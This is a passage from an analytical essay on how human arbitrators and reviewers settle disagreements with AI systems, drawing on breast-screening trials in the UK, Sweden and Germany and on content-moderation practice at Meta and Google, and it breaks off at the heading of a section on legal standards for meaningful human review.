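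Accountability is a popular proposal, but these experiments provide little direct support for it. In an RSNA article about the mammography study, Dratsch suggested making users feel accountable for their decisions, showing them the probability of each output, and teaching them how the system reaches its outputs. In the closest tests, Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate 10% of workers, and Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists $120 for accuracy. Neither incentive had a clear effect. Having to explain a decision to a supervisor might work better than a bonus.

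How a program asks for explanations probably matters too. If resolvers have to write a justification only when they overrule the machine, agreeing with it is easier, as it was for the workers who had to enter a correct figure. Asking for the same explanation whichever side the resolver takes would avoid this.

The results for training and warnings are also discouraging. In the first COMPAS experiment, a written warning that the scores might be biased had no significant effect on accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues gave their radiologists information about the AI's performance, 50 example cases and a comprehension test, but the radiologists still misused its predictions. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat. Rhue told some participants the software's average error, but this had no clear effect on their accuracy until the analysis also accounted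 for how wrong the software was about each woman.

This kind of training also covers the wrong cases for a resolver. A resolver who learns the machine's overall accuracy will expect it to be right in disputes far more often than it is. Practice on past disputes with reliable answers would be more useful, if it included both cases the machine got right and cases it got wrong. Resolvers could then learn m for their own program and the kinds of cases the machine tends to get wrong.

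If people can't learn to combine a machine's answer with their own, the alternative is to keep the two apart. RSNA reported in 2025 that the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol had called for clearly separate roles for AI systems and radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues similarly conclude from their data that, unless radiologists' mistakes in using the AI can be corrected, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. For disputed cases, this favors a resolver who reads blind, with the program combining the scores afterwards.

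## What arbitrators do with a machine's reading in breast screening

Breast screening is a better test of resolvers than essay scoring, because doctors later discover many of the resolvers' mistakes. If arbitrators send home a woman who has cancer, it will usually be diagnosed within a few years. Researchers can then compare how the arbitrators responded to a machine's reading against what happened to the woman.

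### Two readers and a panel

In the UK program, some centers arbitrate only disputed recalls and send a woman straight to a clinic if both readers recall her. Others arbitrate every recall, so the panel can also overrule two readers who agree to recall a woman. Under either rule, the panel doesn't review women whom both readers cleared. Arbitrators can therefore reduce false alarms by canceling recalls, but they can't find a cancer that both readers missed.

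*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) shows what double reading with arbitration achieves without AI. Among 805,206 women at 33 English centers, the first reader recalled 4.76%, and at least one of the two readers recalled 6.19%. Arbitration reduced the final figure to 4.08%, canceling about 17,000 recalls. The program recalled fewer women than the first reader would have alone, and it still found more cancers. Only the second reader spotted 627 of the 7,055 cancers (8.9%). These were more often early cancers confined to the milk ducts, and the invasive ones were smaller, averaging 14.2 mm compared with 16.7 mm for the others.

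Arbitration panels also reject many recalls by human readers. In *Arbitration cancers*, Garnett (2011) reviewed 5,635 arbitrations from one English service, where a third reader settled disputes between the first two. The third reader recalled only 27% of the women, and 128 of them had cancer. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, which covers 401,682 women, the final recall rate was lower than either reader's own. Among women screened before, the two readers recalled 3.90% and 3.61%, and the final rate was 3.01%. A panel that rejects most of a machine's recalls may therefore be treating the machine much as it treats a human reader.

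The two human readers are often not independent. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* found that the second reader was blind to the first reader's decision for only 34.2% of 1.1 million women. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that second readers could see the first opinion at four of five British services, including the two London centers that Warren and colleagues studied. Some of the agreement between human readers may therefore come from the second reader anchoring on the first opinion. An AI system that never sees that opinion should produce more disputes, even if it is no less accurate than the person it replaces.

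### Replacing the second reader in London

Warren and colleagues analyzed data from 45,602 of the 50,000 women in their sample. They left out most of the others because Google's AI system accepts only standard sets of four images and can't process mammograms that show implants.

Every woman was in both arms of the study. In the human arm, the original decisions of the first and second readers determined whether her case went to arbitration. In the AI arm, the AI system's decision replaced the second reader's. There were 3,449 arbitrations in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm. Working in pairs, 22 accredited readers settled all 8,732. They reread the human arm's cases too, so the panels worked under similar conditions in both arms.

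Each pair first looked at the current mammograms and any from the previous screening round, then saw the earlier opinions. These were two sets of written notes and sketches in the human arm, and one set plus the AI's boxes around suspicious areas in the AI arm.

The researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. Of the 723 cancers, 352 were found at the original screening, 136 were interval cancers, found through symptoms before the next screening, and 235 were found at the next screening round. Sensitivity, the share of cancers caught, was bound to look low because more than half of these cancers were not found at the original screening.

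After arbitration, sensitivity was 48.0% in the human arm and 49.2% in the AI arm. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 96.5% and 96.8% respectively. Both results met the criterion the researchers had set in advance, that the AI arm be no more than five percentage points worse.

These similar totals hide a large change in where cancers were lost. The published percentages imply the following counts.

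| What happened to the 723 cancers | Two human readers | Human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reader recalled the woman | 320 | 250 |
| A reader recalled her, but the panel dismissed the case | 56 | 117 |
| Final decision to recall | 347 | 356 |

Replacing the second reader with the AI system removed 70, or more than a fifth, of the shared errors in the top row. But the panels dismissed 61 more cancers than in the human arm, so the final gain was nine cancers, which could be due to chance.

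Almost all of the lost gain was in cancers that the clinics had originally missed. Before arbitration, at least one reader recalled 32.4% of the interval cancers in the AI arm, compared with 15.4% in the human arm. After arbitration, the figures fell to 8.8% and 5.9%.

Predictions of a machine's benefit can also mislead if they leave out arbitrators' decisions. Kelly and colleagues used data on 115,973 women to estimate that replacing the second reader with a machine would raise cancer detection by 17.7% at services that arbitrate all recalls. They could model how many cancers would reach arbitration or the clinic, but not what the panels would decide. In the London figures, the increase was almost the same before arbitration (17%, from 403 cancers to 473), but less than 3% afterward. Other researchers have simulated the panels' decisions, but Warren and colleagues point out that a simulation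 can't fully predict how people will respond to an AI system's opinion.

### More work for the arbitrators

The AI system halved the number of initial human readings in the cases it could process, but it increased arbitration. The share of women whose cases went to a panel rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at the center that arbitrated only disputes, and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the center that arbitrated every recall. The second increase was smaller because that panel already reviewed every case that either human reader recalled.

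Warren and colleagues estimate that if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, total reading time would still fall by 36% at the first center and 44% at the second. However, under the same assumption, their counts of readings and arbitrations imply a reduction of only about a third at each center, close to the 32% that Kelly and colleagues estimate for five services.

Some services allow radiographers to do the initial readings but not arbitration, so the AI system could reduce radiographers' work while adding to that of the radiologists on the panels.

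The extra work also depends on the threshold at which the AI system recalls a woman, and a threshold that suits old images may not suit new ones. Kelly and colleagues set the threshold using images from about 2016, then ran the system alongside normal screening at the two London services in 2023 and 2024, without letting it affect anyone's care. At first, the AI system recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers made the threshold stricter, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

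Newer mammography machines were probably one cause of the shift. If a similar shift happened in routine use, panels would face many false recalls and might learn to dismiss the AI system even when it was right.

### Could the panels tell cancers from false alarms?

The panels wrongly overruled the AI system on 93 cancers, but they also rightly overruled it on 2,307 (74%) of the 3,124 healthy women it had recalled. About 93% of all the arbitrations concerned women without cancer, so a high rejection rate is not in itself a fault. The more important test is whether the panels rejected false recalls at a higher rate than true ones.

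The share of each that survived arbitration can be calculated from the figures before and after it. The second center offers the fairer comparison because its panels arbitrated every recall. At the first center, recalls on which both readers agreed (roughly 750 in the human arm and 360 in the AI arm) count as survivors even though no panel saw them.

| Share of recalls that survived | Both centers, two humans | Both centers, human and AI | Second center, two humans | Second center, human and AI |
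|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 93% | 93% | 90% | 91% |
| Cancers found later | 41% | 25% | 48% | 24% |
| All cancers | 86% | 75% | 84% | 74% |
| False recalls | 40% | 27% | 30% | 25% |

The panels upheld a smaller share of both true and false recalls in the AI arm, which is consistent with their applying a stricter standard to the AI system. If they had instead become better at telling cancers from false alarms, they would have upheld fewer false recalls but just as many true ones.

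But the panels also seem to have been unable to recognize many of the cancers. In the AI arm at the second center, they upheld 24% of the recalls for later cancers and 25% of the false recalls, so a recalled woman whose cancer would be found later was no more likely to be sent for tests than one who had no cancer. Distrust alone can't explain this, because a panel that distrusted the AI system but could see the cancers would have rejected many recalls of both kinds while upholding a larger share of the true ones.

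The panels' decisions on the AI system's recalls show the same pattern. Across both centers, the system recalled roughly 105 of the later cancers, and the panels overruled it on 80 of them, or about 76%. They overruled its false recalls at almost the same rate, 74%.

In the human arm at the second center, the panels upheld 48% of recalls for cancers diagnosed later, compared with 30% of false recalls. The panels may therefore have had some ability to pick out the cancers that human readers had flagged. But this is based on only 29 cancers, and the panels upheld the recalls for 14 of them.

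Panels also make mistakes when no machine is involved. In the human arm, they dismissed 26 of the 352 cancers that the clinics had originally caught on the same mammograms. So a different panel might well have recalled some of the 93 women for whom these panels overruled the AI system.

### Why the panels overruled correct recalls

The simplest explanation is that the AI system often pointed to the wrong place. Warren and colleagues knew the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 cases.

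| What the AI system marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other areas | 20 |
| One cancer but not another | 4 |
| Not the cancer | 36 |

In those 36 cases, a panel that examined the marked area and found nothing suspicious could have reasoned well. Counting these cases as arbitrators' errors credits the AI system with being right that the woman had cancer, even though it was wrong about where the cancer was. Half of the other women had at least one misleading mark or an unmarked second cancer, which might have made the correct mark less convincing.

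The panels also had information that the AI system did not use. Previous mammograms were available for 75% of the overruled cancers, compared with about half of all arbitrations in the AI arm. An area that has looked the same for three years is reassuring, so the old images may have led panels to dismiss slow-growing cancers.

The AI system scored each box, but the panels saw only the boxes, so an area that barely crossed the threshold looked the same as one rated highly suspicious. Warren and colleagues suggest showing the system's confidence and the type of abnormality detected. This would give panels a reason to treat some recalls more seriously, but it could also increase anchoring.

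Distrust probably played a part. Of the 21 readers who completed a survey afterwards, 15 "somewhat trusted" the AI system, the second-lowest of five options, and only five trusted it more than that. Twelve thought it flagged calcifications, small calcium deposits that are often harmless, too readily. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before the study. Their training, which included a ten-minute video and 100 cases with the AI's decision and the correct answer, apparently did not make most of them confident in the system.

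It isn't clear how much of the lower survival rate was due to distrust, since the readers knew which opinion came from the AI and the two arms sent different cases to arbitration. A cleaner test would show panels the same recall and tell some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a colleague. Sossavi and colleagues' experiment with individual radiologists suggests that the source matters.

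We can roughly estimate the effect a discount would have had. If the second center's panels had approved recalls in the AI arm at the same rates as in the human arm, with separate rates for each type of cancer and for false recalls, they would have recalled about 13 more women with cancer and about 155 more without it. That is about 12 false recalls for each additional cancer, compared with about four for each cancer at that center under the existing system.

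The benefit would also be uncertain. Nearly all the additional cancers would be ones doctors found later, and some may have been too small for any test to confirm at the time. The panels in the study knew their decisions would not affect anyone's care, so they might have been more cautious in a clinic.

### Recalls by a machine and by a colleague

Panels made real decisions about patients in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial that ran from April 2021 to June 2022. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and every case that at least one of the three flagged went to a consensus discussion. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) separated the results by which readers had flagged the case.

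| Flagged by | Cases discussed | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| One radiologist and AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The panels were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI system. Yet among the women recalled, those flagged only by the AI system were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those flagged by one radiologist. The panels appear to have applied a double standard, demanding much stronger evidence before acting on the AI system's flag than on a radiologist's.

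A panel with a single standard could also produce this pattern. Suppose it recalls every woman who seems to have at least a 2% chance of cancer. If radiologists flag many women with a 3% chance, while the AI system flags a few with a 20% chance and many with almost none, the panel will recall fewer of the AI's cases and find more cancer among those it recalls. A double standard would show in how the panel treats borderline cases, which the average cancer rate among recalled women doesn't measure. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes a similar caution from the researchers that the signs in AI-flagged images may be less obvious to a radiologist.

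The cases that two radiologists flagged and the AI system did not are harder to explain this way. The panels recalled 360 of these women, and only nine, or one in 40, had cancer. When the AI system agreed with just one radiologist, one in four of the recalled women had cancer. The panels could probably have spared many women an unnecessary recall by giving more weight to the absence of an AI flag, but they would have risked missing some of the nine cancers.

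The trial could confirm cancer only in women whom the panels recalled. The panels dismissed 1,800 women whom only the AI system had flagged, and some of them may have had cancer. Dembrower's team planned to look for later diagnoses among women in the trial, which would show how many cancers the panels had wrongly dismissed.

Panels elsewhere have been more willing to act on an AI system's recalls. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, studied 15,356 women at a German screening unit. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, but the panel saw it. Subtracting the figures for the two radiologists from those for all three readers leaves 861 cases that only the AI system flagged. The panel recalled 149 of these women (17%), ten of whom had cancer.

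The German panel recalled AI-only cases at nearly four times the rate of the Swedish panels. But it found only slightly more cancer, about 12 per 1,000 cases discussed compared with 10 per 1,000. The trials used different AI products, and ten cancers are too few for a precise comparison. Still, the result suggests that the Swedish panels might not have found many more cancers by recalling more of these cases.

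The value of finding these cancers also depends on how dangerous they are. In the German study, nine of the ten were invasive, all of a type that tends to grow slowly. The AI system missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Kelly and colleagues classify 93% of the additional cancers in their model as higher risk, but they put every invasive cancer in that category, so this is compatible with the German finding.

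Despite the panels' reluctance, the Swedish results were good overall. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that in ScreenTrustCAD one radiologist and the AI system found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. A panel can underuse the AI system and still do as well as before if the system replaces the second radiologist well enough.

### Warning the radiologist after the first reading

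Other screening programs use AI to influence the initial readers, so fewer useful findings depend on the panel. In PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites, radiologists could choose to use software with a feature its makers call a safety net. The radiologist reads the mammogram first. If the radiologist sees nothing suspicious but the AI rates the case highly suspicious, the software displays an alert and marks the area, and the radiologist must accept or reject the suggestion.

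Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report what followed the alerts:

- Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, or 48%.
- The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls after a consensus conference.
- Of the recalled women, 204 had cancer, or 38%.

The radiologists reversed their own judgment after about half of the alerts. They had good reason to take the alerts seriously, because the software alerted them only when the AI rated a case as highly suspicious. About 9% of the alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 1% of the cases that only the AI system flagged in Sweden. Nobody knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected, and the other reader might have caught some of the 204 cancers anyway.

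The software also tagged mammograms it classified as clearly normal. Radiologists and panels still recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms had this tag, and only 20 of them (about 1%) had cancer. As in Sweden, people found very little cancer when they recalled women whom the AI system had not marked as suspicious.

With the AI-supported software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The radiologists chose when to use the software, which could have skewed these figures. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for differences between the two groups, but a randomized trial would be stronger evidence.

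### The randomized trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women, provides that evidence for a different design. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The system also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

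Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the control group had 1.76. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether the AI group would do worse, and that group did not. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

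These results complicate the case for independent judgments. The radiologists in MASAI saw the AI's marks, so their opinions were not independent of the machine's. Experiments such as Dratsch's show that wrong suggestions can badly mislead radiologists. Some of MASAI's radiologists may have followed wrong suggestions too, but any such errors did not outweigh the system's overall benefits.

One possible reason is that help during the first reading can prevent some shared errors. In the London study, the AI system also reduced the number of cancers both readers missed, but a panel then had to be persuaded to act on its recalls. MASAI avoided much of this problem by showing the marks to the person making the initial decision. However, the trial tested risk scores and marks together, so its results can't show how much each contributed. It also didn't test whether people can fairly settle disputes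 between a radiologist and a machine, because the AI system had no vote.

### What EDITH could settle

The UK is now testing AI in live screening on a much larger scale in EDITH, a £10 million trial that began in November 2026 and should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). The AI would act as the second reader for most images (Faisal, *NHS Launches the World's Largest AI Breast Screening Trial*, 2026), as it did in the London study.

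If London's arbitration rates held, having a radiologist and an AI system read the mammograms of 100,000 women would lead to 9,400 to 13,800 arbitrations, depending on the center's rule. Having two human readers would lead to 3,900 to 11,300. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

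Unlike the readers in the London study, EDITH's panels will make decisions that affect patients and will have time to get used to the AI system. To learn whether panels discount correct recalls, the researchers would need to record whether a person or the AI system flagged each woman, then follow the women whom the panels did not recall. If some panels also judged recalls without knowing their source, the trial could distinguish distrust of the AI system from difficulty seeing what it had found.

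## Review of machine decisions in content moderation

Platforms learn about moderation mistakes, such as deleting a harmless joke or leaving up a real threat, from users' complaints and reviewers' later judgments. The machine's own decisions can influence both sources. Moderation has no equivalent of the diagnoses that eventually reveal many of the cancers a screening panel dismissed.

### One comment's route to a reviewer

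Suppose someone on a social media platform writes "I'll kill you for eating my leftovers" under a friend's photo. A classifier, a program that estimates how likely a comment is to break a rule, gives it a score between 0 and 1. The platform's software removes comments that score above 0.95, sends those from 0.6 to 0.95 to human reviewers, and leaves the rest up.

| The comment's situation | What leads to another look | Type of trigger |
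|---|---|---|
| It scores 0.97 and software removes it | The person who wrote it appeals | Disagreement between a user and the machine |
| It scores 0.8 | The score is in the middle band | Uncertainty |
| It scores 0.3 and stays up | Another user reports it | Disagreement between a user and the machine |
| Two reviewers reach different verdicts | The platform asks another reviewer | Disagreement between people |

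A reviewer can also disagree with the classifier, for example by recognizing that the comment scored 0.8 is a joke. The reviewer's decision normally settles the case, unless the reviewer passes it to a specialist. These disagreements reveal little about the classifier's confident decisions, because the review queue contains only posts on which the classifier was unsure. If the joke scores 0.97, the platform discovers the mistake only if the author appeals or an audit happens to include the comment.

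Changing the thresholds for automatic removal changes which mistakes users have to find. In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of posts a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company then raised the thresholds, required several layers of review in some cases, and turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes. It also began to rely more on users' reports for less severe violations.

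Meta says these changes halved its mistakes in the US by the end of March 2025. A higher threshold also tends to leave more violations up. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%, and Meta attributed the rise partly to its work on reducing mistakes.

### Language models as a second opinion

Bernard (2025) notes in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* that the changes Meta announced in January 2025 included using large language models to give "a second opinion on some content". Meta's first-quarter report describes a related use, a form of confidence routing in which a model takes posts out of the reviewers' queue when it is highly confident that they break no rule. The report doesn't explain who decides the outcome when a language model and a classifier, or a model and a reviewer, disagree.

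*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Google researchers, describes a design called human rater validation. A person and a language model both rate the same comment. If they disagree and the model is confident enough, one or more other people rate it, and the majority of the human raters decides. The model's rating is therefore a check score, like e-rater's on the GRE.

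Thomas and colleagues simulated this with 80,000 ratings under four policies. The model differed from the human raters on 5,896 of them, or 7.4%. The researchers themselves then judged 100 disputed comments under each policy.

| Policy | Model right | Human rater right | Too little context to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 49% | 43% | 8% |
| Harassment | 43% | 47% | 10% |
| Election misinformation | 43% | 52% | 5% |
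| Violent extremism | 34% | 50% | 16% |

The model matched the human raters on more than 92% of all ratings but was right in only about 42% of the disputes, which is still often enough to make the check useful. If the sample is typical, the first rater was wrong on about 2,500 of the 80,000 comments, and other raters could correct these errors by rereading 7.4% of the total. In one case, the model flagged a friendly-looking comment that ended in "88", a Nazi code that the rater had probably missed. These figures are rough because the researchers, unlike the raters, were not trained for the task and could not see the conversation around each comment.

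Human rater validation saves no labor, because a person has to rate everything first. Thomas and colleagues therefore also tested a model as a filter on a queue of user reports, about 90% of which were about content that broke no rule. For 30 days, they ran the model on 2,700 of these reports without using its output in any decision. The filter could have removed 41.5% of the queue while still sending reviewers 95.1% of the violations.

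For every 1,000 reports, that means people have 415 fewer to rate, and about five real violations are dismissed without anyone reviewing them. In each of those five cases, a user was right to object to the platform leaving something up, and a machine would have rejected the objection. Thomas and colleagues recommend that appeals against a model's decision never go back to the same model. A filter on user reports arguably needs a similar rule if the same model made the original decision.

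Lai and colleagues proposed "conditional delegation" for content moderation in 2022. People write rules describing the kinds of posts on which they trust the model, which decides those posts and leaves the rest to people. People therefore help determine which posts the model handles alone, but nobody reviews its individual decisions on those posts.

Platforms have since moved much further toward automation, partly because of volume. Meta once told the Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews its moderation, that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. The Board pointed out that even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes daily. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarizes a Financial Times story, reports that language models have replaced roughly half of Meta's human review requests. For some types of content, Meta planned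 to pass 90% by the end of 2026, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). TikTok announced in August 2025 that it would lay off moderators in favor of AI systems.

### What reviewers see and how long they have

Google's published experiments describe what reviewers see on the screen in more detail than most sources do. In the text pilot, the software highlighted keywords in the post that the model had picked out to explain its verdict. Raters who had opted in used the highlights for two weeks, on more than 500 items. Compared with the previous two weeks, the share of violations they caught rose by nine percentage points, and the share of their flags that were correct rose by 11. The time they took did not change significantly.

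These improvements are large, but the second period had no group without highlights, so a change in the posts or in the raters' experience could explain part of them. The raters were also volunteers, who may have been more willing than others to use the highlights well.

Video is harder to review because a violation may last only a few seconds. Deodhar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews*, tested two ways of pointing Google's raters to suspicious moments. The first showed the model's scores as a line graph along the video's timeline, so raters could jump to the peaks. The second marked segments in advance, labeled each with the rule it might break, and let raters accept or reject it. To measure accuracy, two of 400 generalist raters and one of 150 experts independently reviewed each video, and the expert's decision counted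 as correct.

On videos with hints, the line graph increased the share of violations that generalists caught by about 4%, and the marked segments increased it by another 14%. The share of their flags that were correct rose by 4% with the line graph and by another 7% with the marked segments. Each change is relative to the previous version.

Deodhar and colleagues saw little sign of automation bias. Raters accepted 35% of the suggested segments, close to the 40% minimum accuracy the designers had set for the suggestions. But the closeness of these figures doesn't show that raters accepted the right ones. If 40 of 100 suggestions are correct, someone who accepts 35 at random will on average accept 14 correct suggestions and 21 wrong ones.

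Deodhar and colleagues also report that 56% of the segments raters submitted did not overlap with any suggestion. However, the suggestions covered only 18 of the platform's hundreds of detailed rules, so raters had to find many violations themselves.

The improvement relative to the experts is better evidence that raters were thinking, but it is weaker if the experts saw the hints. Deodhar and colleagues write that the experts looked "beyond" the hints, which suggests that they did see them. If so, when a hint misled both an expert and a generalist, their shared error would count as a success.

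Time limits also matter. Deodhar and colleagues attribute the experts' better decisions partly to their having no productivity targets, unlike the generalists. The line graph shortened reviews of violating videos longer than ten minutes by 14%, and of those longer than half an hour by 20%. With marked segments, reviews took 3% longer than with the graph, but raters labeled 24% more segments per video. Neither Google paper gives the time allowed per item. Thomas and colleagues say only that a human rating takes "seconds to minutes", which could cover both a glance and a careful second reading.

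### Disputes between customers and merchants

Some moderators have to decide which of two people is more believable, and a machine's suggestion could help them resist irrelevant details. Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Power Echoes*. They took 100 real disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review site, and made altered versions of each. Most alterations added one detail to one side's statement, such as an appeal to the platform's rules, a threat, an offer of compensation, or a link that led nowhere.

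Fifty people each judged 70 disputes on a five-point scale, from strong support for the merchant to strong support for the customer. Half of them also saw a suggestion that they believed came from an AI.

When people saw no suggestions, five kinds of detail made them more likely to side with the merchant: appeals to rules, threats, compensation, technical language and extra text. Threats and requests for compensation hurt the customer's case even when the customer made them. In interviews, participants described merchants' threats as official and customers' threats as emotional.

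When people saw the AI's suggestions, technical language no longer had a significant effect, and threats had a weaker effect. In disputes that contained a threat, support for the customer was about 12 percentage points higher than among people who judged alone. But appeals to rules favored the merchant more strongly, and the empty links, which had no significant effect on people who judged alone, also favored the merchant. One participant trusted the links because they assumed the AI had verified them.

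The supposed AI's verdict was the same for the original dispute and every altered version. A person who copied it would have given every version the same answer and shown no bias. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from people deferring to the AI, although the remaining biases show that they did not always copy it.

The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and always matched them to the verdicts of Dianping's volunteer reviewers, so the experiment didn't test the effect of bad advice. The pace was also gentle, with a recommended break after ten cases a day. Some of the statistics appear to contain copying errors. The same test result, 4.375, is reported for three different effects but fits the reported size of only one, so the direction of the findings is more reliable than their exact size.

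### What a reversal rate measures

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive about their moderation decisions and how many decisions they reverse. The figures can be hard to compare even within one company. Meta warns in its report on Facebook for April to September 2024 that it could not always separate Facebook's data from that of its other services.

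A more basic problem is that users choose what to appeal, so the share of successful appeals is not an error rate. The Texas rescoring figures had the same problem. If software removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and only 20 of the 100 wronged users appeal, then appeals can reveal at most 20 of the 100 errors.

| | Appeals against wrong removals | Appeals against correct removals | Decisions reversed | Reversal rate |
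|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few other users appeal, and reviewers are always right | 20 | 18 | 20 | 53% |
| Appealing becomes easier, so more users try | 20 | 90 | 20 | 18% |
| Few others appeal, but reviewers miss half the mistakes | 20 | 18 | 10 | 26% |

The software is wrong on 10% of its removals in every row. The reversal rate falls when more people appeal without good reason or when reviewers defer to the machine. A low rate could therefore mean that the software is accurate or that the review is poor.

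These figures leave out most missed violations. Someone who posts a threat has no reason to appeal when it stays up, and the person it targets may never see it. Other people can report it, but many will scroll past.

A very high reversal rate can also result from a single mistake that software repeats many times. Meta keeps banks of banned images, and its software removes any post that matches one. The Verge reported in 2022 that a cartoon had been added to one of these banks by mistake. Reviewers sided with 98% of the 215 people who appealed, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case. The Board suggested that successful appeals should trigger a review of the bank itself, which could have corrected the cause of the removals as well as the individual results.

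Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Meta reported fewer appeals and fewer restored posts in early 2025, but it had also removed less content. Restorations fall when a company makes fewer mistakes, but also when users give up on appealing. In November 2026, Meta employees said it had become harder for users to get mistakes fixed, according to Harrison Dupré.

Checking a sample of removals avoids relying on the users who choose to appeal. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. It also estimates that less than 0.1% of all content was removed wrongly. People post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and for 200 billion items that upper limit would be 200 million wrong removals.

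In the following quarter, a software bug more than doubled the number of wrong removals for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls "a very brief period". The report does not state how long this lasted or how the company noticed the bug. This would be useful to know, because a bug that makes software give high confidence scores to wrong decisions would not send any more posts to human reviewers.

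### When reviewers and classifiers learn from each other

Reviewers must still decide which removals in a random sample were correct, and their training can change those decisions. Meta has reviewers label samples of content to estimate how much of what people see breaks its rules. On Instagram, its estimate for nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta said the increase was only apparent, because changes to its reviewers' training and procedures had affected how they labeled the samples.

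A change in training moved the estimate by about half. The new labels may well be better, but content moderation has no equivalent of a later cancer diagnosis to show whether the old or the new reviewers were closer to the truth. For many posts, the truth depends on how the company interprets its own rules.

Platforms use reviewers' labels to train classifiers, which can make reviewers and classifiers agree more without making either more accurate. Suppose a classifier flags 100 jokes as threats. Reviewers who see only the posts recognize 60 as jokes and wrongly confirm the other 40. When the platform starts highlighting words such as "kill", reviewers wrongly confirm 55. Their agreement with the classifier has risen from 40% to 55%, but their accuracy has fallen from 60% to 45%. If the platform trains its next classifier on these labels, the training data will include 55 jokes labeled as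 threats instead of 40.

Hiding the classifier's output would prevent its highlights from misleading reviewers, but it would not reveal errors the classifier had already learned from the reviewers' own labels.

Thomas and colleagues' experiments show that wrong labels can make a model less accurate. Before the model judged a comment, they showed it five similar comments with human verdicts. When they reversed one of these verdicts, the model's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 94.0% on election misinformation and from 91.1% to 88.9% on hate speech.

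Google's video system has the same loop, since raters' responses to the hints can help train the model that produces them. The model's performance on three types of violation improved by 5% to 9% within three months of the first hints. Deodhar and colleagues measured this on labels that raters had made without the model's suggested segments. This is a good safeguard, but it would still miss errors that raters had picked up from the written rules or from months of working with hints.

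Independent labels take a long time to produce. According to PPC Land, Meta's expert reviewers train for about two months, and collecting several thousand of their labels takes several more. A company that automates most of its moderation will also have fewer experienced reviewers to draw on. Meta has begun using AI to help measure how common violations are, as well as to find them. If both uses rely on similar models, the measurement may overlook the same types of post that enforcement misses.

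The same question applies to Meta's claim that its newer systems make fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Meta says it compares each system with its most experienced reviewers before deployment, but the claim is hard to assess without knowing who labeled the test cases, whether they worked blind, and whether the system had trained on their labels. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs call the move to these systems promising but ask for more assessment, published findings and independent oversight.

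There also seems to be no public figure for how often Meta's reviewers overrule its classifiers. Such a figure would need context, because reviewers mostly see uncertain cases. A blind random audit would be more informative, because it would also cover posts that software removed or left up with high confidence. Publishing the results by language would help too, since Meta's employees say its AI systems have particular trouble with nuance outside English.

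## What the law counts as meaningful human review

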